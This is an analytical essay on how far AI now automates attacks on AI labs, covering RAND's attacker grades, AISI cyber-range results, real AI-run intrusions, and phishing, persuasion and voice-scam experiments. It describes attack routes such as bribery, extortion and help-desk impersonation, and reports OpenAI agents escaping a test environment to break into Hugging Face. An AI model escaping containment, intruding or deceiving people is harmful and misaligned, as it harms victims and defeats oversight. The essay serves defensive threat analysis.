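# Where human attackers keep an edge as AI takes over routine intrusion work

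## What attackers want from AI labs and the routes open to them

Breaking into a computer network used to take skilled people from start to finish, but AI systems now do much of that work. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) described a campaign against French websites that Google's analysts believe AI ran without a human at any stage of the intrusion. If AI can do this, which parts of an attack still need a person?

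Where human attackers keep an edge matters to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal what the labs know. They can break in over the network, but they can also bribe an engineer, get an accomplice hired, walk into an office or tamper with a supplier's product. Skilled human attackers may keep an edge in these older methods as hacking gets easier for everybody, though AI may take over much of that work too.

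### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, followed by movement through it to a target. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an intrusion into seven stages, using a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists fourteen tactics. Both lists can be condensed into four stages.

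In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what software the target runs, who administers it and who works on what. Initial access is the first foothold in the network. It might come from a stolen password or a zero-day, which is a software flaw that attackers can use before its vendor knows of it. In the movement stage, the attacker maps the network, collects more passwords, gains wider permissions and crosses from machine to machine to reach the data. In the last stage, theft, the attacker copies the data and gets it out, preferably without anyone noticing.

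Human methods enter this sequence at different points. An employee who falls for a fake login page supplies the initial access, and software can do the rest. A researcher who already works with the secret files needs no foothold and little movement, and can begin at the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that real campaigns typically chain several techniques. So it makes more sense to ask which individual steps need a person than whether "spying" or "hacking" as a whole does.

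### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), treated them as a lab's most valuable asset because they embody nearly all of its spending on data, computing power and research to produce them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids those costs but must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for models of that generation. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

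Model weights are large, which helps the defender. The files for a leading model run to terabytes, and a lab can keep them on a small number of servers and monitor the data that leaves.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better AI models, including new model designs and ways to clean training data, improve a model after its main training, and run it faster. They are valuable because they quickly reduce the need for hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell nearly threefold each year.

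Stealing an insight gives an attacker something different from stealing a model. The RAND researchers use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. They would still have needed the computers, data and engineers to train one. A thief who lacks these can sell the insight to somebody who has them.

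Insights are also much harder to protect, because they sit in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads. They range in size from a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines to a single idea. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

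### Routes through people, buildings and suppliers

An attack route is a distinct way to reach an asset, such as a bribe, a stolen password or a tampered software package. These are the main ones that do not begin with an attack on the lab's own computers:

- In social engineering, the attacker deceives people into giving access or information, for instance with a fake email from the IT department.
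- In recruitment, the attacker pays, persuades, seduces or blackmails someone who already has access.
- In elicitation, the attacker draws secrets out of a researcher through seemingly innocent conversation, at a conference or online.
- Some employees steal on their own initiative, and some carry what they know to their next employer.
- In candidate placement, the attacker gets their own person hired.
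- In a physical attack, someone enters a building to take a device, plant one or read a screen over a colleague's shoulder.
- In surveillance from outside, the attacker photographs screens through a window or points a directional microphone at a meeting.
- In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches the lab through its software, hardware, vendors or contractors.
- An attacker can also gain a hold over the whole company, through an investment or grant that looks innocent at first.

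An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, means getting secrets through people by recruitment, bribery, coercion, placement or casual questioning.

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 attack routes for model weights. The 2026 study lists 44 for insights, adding elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside one, looking over shoulders, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Only the last is purely a software attack. The study added the other five because a person can repeat an insight or glimpse it on a whiteboard, but can't do that with a terabyte of weights. The experts RAND consulted also ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as their chief worry.

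### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Attackers' resources vary widely, so RAND sorts their operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the scale unchanged from the 2024 study.

| Grade | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
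| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
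| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes about the same investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap. The grouping doesn't reflect insiders' resources, since a disgruntled researcher has no team and no million dollars.

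The headcounts measure capability, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it can do roughly what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, whether people or AI do the work. One criminal with a good set of AI agents could therefore reach OC3 in technical skill. OC4 looks harder to reach that way because it includes capabilities that better hacking software doesn't supply. RAND's hundred people include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers, and they can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

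Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker grades. A lab at SL3, for example, can likely stop an OC3 operation. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, describing it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. A lab can aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. The measures range from ordinary password policies to restrictions on where researchers may travel.

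### What could keep a step in human hands

Four features of a step give some reason to expect that people will go on doing it.

The most obvious reason a step still needs a human is that someone has to be physically present. In 2004, in a case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Someone had to enter that room, but it didn't have to be an expert. If an AI system could hire and direct a cleaner or a courier, it could do the planning and need a human only for the work on site.

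Some steps require an identity that survives checks. To get a job at a lab, an applicant may have to produce papers, references and a work history, appear in several interviews as the same person, and then keep showing up for work. Forging any one of these is easier than making them all agree when an employer compares them. A real identity holds up best, so a capable intelligence service may train a real person for years and help them become a strong candidate before they apply.

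A step may also require the attacker to deliver a bribe or make a credible threat. This requirement protects against AI attackers less than it first appears to, because money and compromising information can be sent electronically. In one standard method of extortion described by RAND, the attacker talks someone into a small favour, then reveals that it was a serious and possibly illegal breach and threatens to report it. Nothing in this method obviously requires a human. Having a love affair with the target, providing a safe new life abroad or threatening physical harm more obviously does.

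The last feature, the least visible and perhaps the most important, is that some steps allow few attempts because failure exposes the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated approach works once in a hundred tries. An attacker who can make 500 independent tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). If the first failure alerts the lab and ends the operation, the chance is 1%. A human recruiter who succeeds three times in ten would then be thirty times as likely to succeed, and worth a very large salary. The attack tools in Google's account traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, according to Otto. Those traces matter a lot to an attacker who wants one particular lab and will get one chance, though they hardly matter to someone working through a long list of poorly defended websites.

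These features don't all support the same conclusion. People may still do a task because AI cannot do it, because they do it better, or because they do it more cheaply. Software without a body cannot carry a microphone into a room. A person may merely be better at winning a wary researcher's trust over several months, and that lead could shrink with each new model. A state that already employs trained recruiters pays far less for one more operation than it paid to build the service, as RAND notes of state capabilities in general, so it might keep using people even where AI would do just as well.

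Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it drastically reduces the time, effort or knowledge needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of it. On that view, AI is dangerous once it is good enough and cheap enough for attackers who could never have afforded an expert, even if the expert is still better. I think that's right for any step an attacker can repeat freely, so the human advantage at those steps should not reassure a lab much. That advantage matters much more at steps where one mistake ends the operation.

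### Three grades of automation

Three grades describe how far AI has taken over each step of an attack. A step is "done in the field" if attackers have used AI to carry it out in a real operation. It is "shown in tests" if researchers have had AI carry it out in an experiment but no real case is known. It is "not shown" if there is no public evidence of either.

A step's grade can change quickly. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decision points. They also described laboratory studies in which AI systems probed networks for weaknesses on their own. But they had found no report of a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Nine months later Google published such a report, which changed the grade for unattended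 intrusion to "done in the field".

That grade sets a fairly low bar, because it shows only that attackers did something, not how well it would work against a harder target. The victims in Google's case appear to have been French media, entertainment and education sites, which are much easier targets than the servers that hold a leading lab's weights.

"Not shown" needs even more careful interpretation here, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experiments can fill some of that gap for hacking, since a researcher can build a practice network and test an AI system on it. They can do far less for bribery and blackmail, since no ethics board is likely to approve a realistic trial. For those routes, a lack of public evidence is weak evidence that AI cannot do the work.

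## How much of a network intrusion AI now carries out

AI systems can now carry out every stage of a network intrusion, and attackers have used them at every stage against real targets. The risk to well-defended companies is less clear. In tests, the best models take over fairly secure practice networks without help, but in publicly known attacks, AI has mostly exploited old weaknesses in poorly defended systems and left plenty of traces.

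### Tests on practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model can attack safely. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI lab Anthropic, became the first to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens would probably do better.

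AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the later version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a range built around the systems that run industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

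AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks. It estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

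The newest results come from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest flagship models solved it in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, a small part of the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest grade of attacker. The model may still fail sometimes, but one with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty.

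Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised AISI on its harder ranges. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

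Zero Energy is only one network, and the same models have done worse on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a set of challenges using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% at the Easy level, 30% at Medium and 39% at Hard, and solved none of the Elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the first three levels. On a separate test of complete attacks, in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

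### Why a real target can be harder

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower start the model with a foothold in the network, so they don't test initial access. Nobody monitors the networks, they have no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy's stronger controls resolve part of that doubt, but not how a model would do against a security team that notices it and fights back.

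Live defenders can change how far an intrusion gets. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that staff from the US cybersecurity agency CISA carried out test attacks on two organisations and gained a foothold in both. The water facility quickly isolated the attackers and stopped them from going further. The government body's systems raised alerts, but the organisation failed to act on them. The attackers were people, and two organisations is a tiny sample, but an AI model that had broken into both equally well would also have looked far more capable in the government test than in the water test.

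AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a customer using the public versions would not get the same performance. Real attackers can get around this by using models that refuse less. The FBI examined attackers' copies of ARTEX, an AI attack tool that its developer intended for authorised security testing, and found that they most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. In Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the FBI attributes these models' popularity to decent capability, low cost and a lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the job as a security test. Attackers who choose them probably give up some skill compared with the models that AISI tested. This disadvantage may be temporary, as access to today's restricted capabilities could spread.

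### Finding targets and getting in

AI has gone furthest in scanning for weak targets. In a case Google reported in September 2026, one attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours. The attacker stole thousands of login credentials, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The AI managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and rotated internet addresses without manual help.

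At that time Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced one on 16 November. It was used in the campaign against French websites, which centred on a system that Google calls exploit_agent. When a vendor patches widely used web software, exploit_agent compares the code before and after the patch to infer what the flaw was. It then drafts an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it automatically. Google's analysts found exploit_agent on an exposed server next to data from its victims, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

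Google's analysts believe that no human took part at any stage, but Otto quotes them as saying only that the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which takes an intrusion only as far as the first foothold. The server also held scripts for exploring networks from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server later. A person could have run those scripts by hand. A person certainly had some part in setting up the system, since its configuration file has a comment showing the user where to enter access keys.

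Exploit_agent works on flaws that vendors have already fixed. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because the patch limits how much code the AI has to study. Attacks on newly disclosed flaws leave defenders very little time. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably used language models in the same way hit hundreds of organisations. But much of this AI-written code is useless. After vendors patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto notes that most did not work.

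A company that patches within hours has less to fear from attacks on known flaws, so zero-days matter more to a well-run AI lab. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and 8 in 2025. The count includes all exploited zero-days, however attackers found them, so it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI. August is also only one month, and defenders may be getting better at noticing zero-day attacks.

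More direct evidence came in May 2026, when Google described the first publicly documented zero-day exploit that attackers had built with AI help. A criminal group used language models to find a logic flaw in a popular system administration tool and to write code that got past its two-factor login. Google's discovery may have prevented mass exploitation, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. The case shows AI helping human attackers, not finding and using a zero-day by itself.

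Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar point from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, who warned in November that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale but has not invented new ways to attack.

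### Moving through the network and taking data

By 2025, AI was carrying out the later stages of intrusions. That autumn, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one that AI carried out almost entirely. AI did 80–90% of the work in this campaign, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and people did the rest.

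An attack on an unnamed internet service provider, which Microsoft described in December 2026, gives a better idea of the speed. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. By 13 minutes, webshells were running on three more servers. When direct connections out of the network failed, the attacker built a relay through another server within minutes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the techniques were largely familiar, but that the attacker changed passwords, tools and routes after each failure and ran several jobs in parallel.

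The provider contained the attack within a few hours. Microsoft's timings leave out any preparation before the first recorded event, so the whole operation may have taken much longer than 13 minutes.

Microsoft linked the attack to AI because the compromised servers were communicating with a machine that hosted CyberStrikeAI, another tool intended for authorised testing. Microsoft said the link could not show how the work was "divided between the operator and AI capabilities". Decipher goes a little further and says the operation set up the relay autonomously, though it allows that a human may have guided it. The constant small adjustments look like an AI agent's work, but Microsoft's caution seems right.

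*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes similar campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. AI agents used standard tools to automate intrusions across several platforms and left distinctive traces. Other attackers automate only single steps. Riley describes several AI tools used this way, including CAIRN, an open-source tool used by an intruder in the US aerospace sector.

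In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those got in, though neither caused major disruption (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The overall success rate is probably lower than four in five, because a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Italy's response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours by combining flaws, poor configuration and stolen passwords.

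It is harder to say whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true if many attackers use AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

The table grades each stage on this evidence. Initial access and movement have two rows each because the evidence that AI carries out the work is much weaker for the harder tasks in both stages.

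| Stage | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Done in the field | The six-hour credential campaign; the Swiss cases | Little |
| Initial access through a known flaw | Done in the field | Exploit_agent | The victims seem to have been easy targets |
| Initial access through a zero-day | Done in the field, with people involved | The criminal group's login bypass | How much of the work people did |
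| Movement through an ordinary network | Done in the field | The internet provider; Anthropic's 2025 case | How much the operator guided the AI |
| Movement through a hardened network | Shown in tests | Zero Energy | How a live security team would change the result |
| Theft of data | Done in the field | The provider's subscriber records | Whether AI could quietly remove terabytes from a monitored system |

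### What people still did

People still set the aim. The operator of exploit_agent seems to have been most interested in French websites, a preference that had to come from a person. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. But agents that scan for unpatched systems already choose individual victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without any person having picked the company as a target.

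A person might need only one sentence to choose the target for an attack on an AI lab. A model can reach OpenAI's highest risk level, "Critical", by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said its early evaluations could not rule this out. So people will probably keep choosing the target, but only because they want to, and doing so hardly slows an attack down.

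Attackers seem even freer to choose whether a person approves the AI's steps. People approved steps at the critical points of the 2025 espionage campaign, but a year later Google's analysts found nobody doing so. An attacker might stop in order to move faster, since a person who had to approve every command in the attack on the internet provider would have struggled to keep up. Mistakes also harm attackers less than defenders, because when an attacker's agent crashes a server, the server belongs to someone else. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

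Some attackers will keep a person in charge anyway. An intelligence service that has spent two years getting close to one lab has a lot to lose from a careless command, and may want an experienced officer to approve anything risky. It could stop requiring that approval once it trusted the AI enough.

Human attackers are most likely to have a real advantage in staying unnoticed. The tools in Google's report were noisy, and Unit 42 also found distinctive traces. But the attackers in these cases mostly wanted speed or large numbers of victims and had little reason to be quiet, and the models in AISI's two older ranges had none. There are already signs that AI can be stealthier. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once, and evading detection is among the skills they cover. Italy's response team warned that each action by the agents it observed looked like normal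 traffic by itself, so defenders had to look at the source, frequency and order of requests.

The public record is also biased toward noisy attacks, because investigators are much more likely to find them than quiet ones. The evidence therefore suggests only that skilled people are probably still better at staying hidden in a closely watched network. Nothing in it suggests that they will stay better for long. An agent can learn to be patient and take small, ordinary-looking steps, so a lab that relies on catching clumsy attackers should expect fewer of them.

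The last job is using what the attacker has stolen. AI can do this with passwords, and the agents in the Italian cases already used stolen credentials as one way into systems. Model weights and algorithmic insights take much more work, because a thief who doesn't sell them has to put them to use and hide where they came from. That will probably require an organisation of people for some time. But this work begins after the lab has lost its files, so the need for people doesn't prevent the intrusion.

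## Deceiving employees by email, phone and video

An attacker who cannot find a flaw in a lab's software can still trick an employee into letting them in. Many people assume this requires a human attacker. The software executive Kevin Surace argued in *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* (Communications of the ACM) that AI lacks "direct experience with other humans in the enterprise", and so misses context that a person would pick up.

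Experiments give little support to the view that human attackers keep an edge in written deception. By 2024, AI could write phishing emails about as well as experts, and it has since done better than people at winning trust in text chats. Live phone calls are the main exception, since criminals still pay people to make them. But a lab can adopt defences that work however convincing the caller is.

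### The steps of a deception

In a typical deception, the attacker chooses a person, researches them and invents a pretext, a false story that explains the request. The attacker then makes contact, keeps the exchange going while the target asks questions, and uses whatever the target gives away.

An attacker might target the IT help desk, which handles employees' login problems. The attacker picks an engineer to impersonate, learns enough about them to answer simple questions, then calls and claims to have lost their phone. If the help desk resets the engineer's account, the attacker can log in and proceed with an ordinary network intrusion.

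Attackers already use AI for the early steps of an intrusion. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found attackers using generative AI to choose targets, get into networks and develop malware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business, describes attackers using language models for reconnaissance and highly personalised social engineering. Neither report gives a figure for how often AI completed a whole step without a person directing it.

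### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, open a file or enter a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, which used to take a lot of work.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could research and write targeted phishing emails by itself. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. Among recipients of ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for emails from human experts and 54% for emails produced entirely by AI. When humans gave the AI some help, 56% clicked. In similar studies a year earlier, AI had needed human help to match the experts.

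The AI tool searched the web for each person, usually reading two to five sources, and wrote a profile. Its information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and its profiles were inaccurate for 4% of participants. A sample profile of one of the researchers listed an interest in AI safety, a paper they had co-written and people they had worked with. Many employees of AI labs have similar information about them online.

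The study was too small to prove that AI and experts were equally good. With about 25 people in each group, either 54% figure could easily be off by nearly 20 percentage points. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. An expert who spent an hour on every target might have done better, but few attackers have time to do that for more than a handful of people. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has a large audience.

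A click is also only the first step in a theft. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, criticises many user studies for not measuring even clicks, only whether people find a message credible or recognise it as phishing. Someone can be suspicious of an email and click anyway, or believe it and be too busy to respond.

Later work suggests that how well an attacker researches the target matters a lot. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that AI had written from targets' public social media posts. Seven of the ten emails rated most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. Adding details can also backfire, because a wrong one may expose the attacker's story as false. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) therefore compared AI-written messages containing four different levels of workplace information,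 though it measured what people said they would do rather than real clicks. A lab can make an attacker's research harder by keeping project names, team structures and approval procedures private, but this won't help much against an attacker who has already broken into an employee's mailbox.

### Winning trust by text

In a conversation, the target can ask questions, so an attacker has to stay convincing for longer than in a single email. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI and people persuade in conversation. The study recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some quiz takers chatted with another participant, who earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, and a control group had no partner.

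Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. These figures understate the difference, because people get some questions wrong without being deceived. Quiz takers in the control group were right 70% of the time. Human deception lowered that to 62%, and Claude's lowered it to 55%, a drop about twice as large.

Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders but lost roughly one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. Quiz takers who confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, but rejecting a human's false argument had no such effect. This weakness could matter in a deception that lasts for months, though it matters much less to an attacker who needs one password reset.

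*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer relationship, of the kind used in romance-baiting. In this scam, criminals build emotional intimacy over weeks of messages and then push the victim into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that imitated human texting habits, including typos and pauses. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (four people). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI.

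The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and an experienced con artist or intelligence officer would probably have done much better. The partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old.

AI does not win every such comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies, and that the context of the persuasion explained much of the variation. Neither the quiz nor the WhatsApp experiment involved a wary engineer with valuable secrets, so we can't use them to predict how often AI would succeed at a lab. But they are strong evidence that AI, like humans, can win a stranger's trust.

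### Phone and video calls

In phone phishing, or vishing, the attacker has to respond within seconds. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that made such calls without a human. It transcribed the target's speech, used a language model to write a reply and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

ViKing called 240 people who were playing employees of a made-up company, and 52% of them gave away sensitive information. The rate was 77% among those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The participants had nothing real to lose, which probably made them more careless than real employees would be. ViKing made all the calls, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human would have done better.

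Research on how human these voices sound gives mixed results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short scam recordings, eight with AI voices and eight with human voices. The listeners identified the voices correctly only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI.

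In live conversation, the AI voices did far worse. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine AI voice systems and collected 2,968 judgements of whether a speaker was human. Listeners took the AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems understood the conversation well, but their rhythm, emotion and manner revealed that they were not human.

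The two results are compatible, since reading out a script is easier than holding a conversation. Bhatti and colleagues used clips of 10 to 15 seconds, with hesitations written in. A help desk call is closer to the conversations in the other study, but a help desk worker is trying to solve a problem and may never wonder whether the caller is a machine. In the ViKing experiment, 68% of participants found the call realistic, even with 2024 technology. Li and colleagues collected their judgements by September 2025, and voice systems have had over a year to improve since then.

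Live video is fairly easy to fake. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), an attacker needs only one public photo and a consumer graphics card to swap their face for someone else's during a live call. In one widely reported case, an employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. People are only moderately good at spotting fake video. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether recorded clips showed the person named. They were right 81% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

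A face swap changes only how the caller looks, so a person usually still has to do the talking. Romance scammers use face swaps this way in brief calls to convince victims that the persona is real, and some job applicants use them in interviews. If AI did the talking too, it would have the same problems with rhythm and emotion as it does on the phone.

### What attackers do in practice

Deception starts between a sixth and just over a fifth of breaches, according to figures from Mandiant and Verizon. In the 2025 intrusions that Mandiant investigated, attackers got in through voice phishing in 11% of cases, email phishing in 6% and software flaws in 32%. Verizon's figures are 16% for phishing, 6% for pretexting (building a false relationship, often by phone) and 31% for software flaws. Deception's true share is probably higher, because some of the stolen passwords that Verizon counts separately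 must have come from deceived employees.

Small differences between these figures don't mean much. Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon's figure for stolen passwords has fallen recently partly because pretexting is now counted separately. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's study of 602 breached organisations found phishing by voice or text message in 17% of attacks and other social engineering, such as posing as help desk staff, in 13%.

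The companies also report different trends in email phishing. It fell from 14% to 6% of Mandiant's cases in a year, but Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that in early 2026 phishing was again the most common way in for attackers in cases handled by another security company, Cisco Talos. AI may be helping with these attacks. Cisco Talos (2026) described a fake login page of a kind an attacker could build with a few AI prompts and no code.

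The move towards phone calls is clearer, at least among Mandiant's clients. Email filters have improved, and a live caller doesn't have to get past them. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median success rate for lures by voice or text message was 40% higher than for email. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common way into cloud systems, accounting for 23% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, while software flaws accounted for 6%. The cloud figures may be more relevant to a company that keeps much of its work there.

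Many of these callers target help desks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that use help desks to get around multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In spring 2025 attackers hit several British retailers, including Marks & Spencer, whose chairman later told MPs that the intruders had got in through impersonation. Press reports linked the attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly English-speaking hackers.

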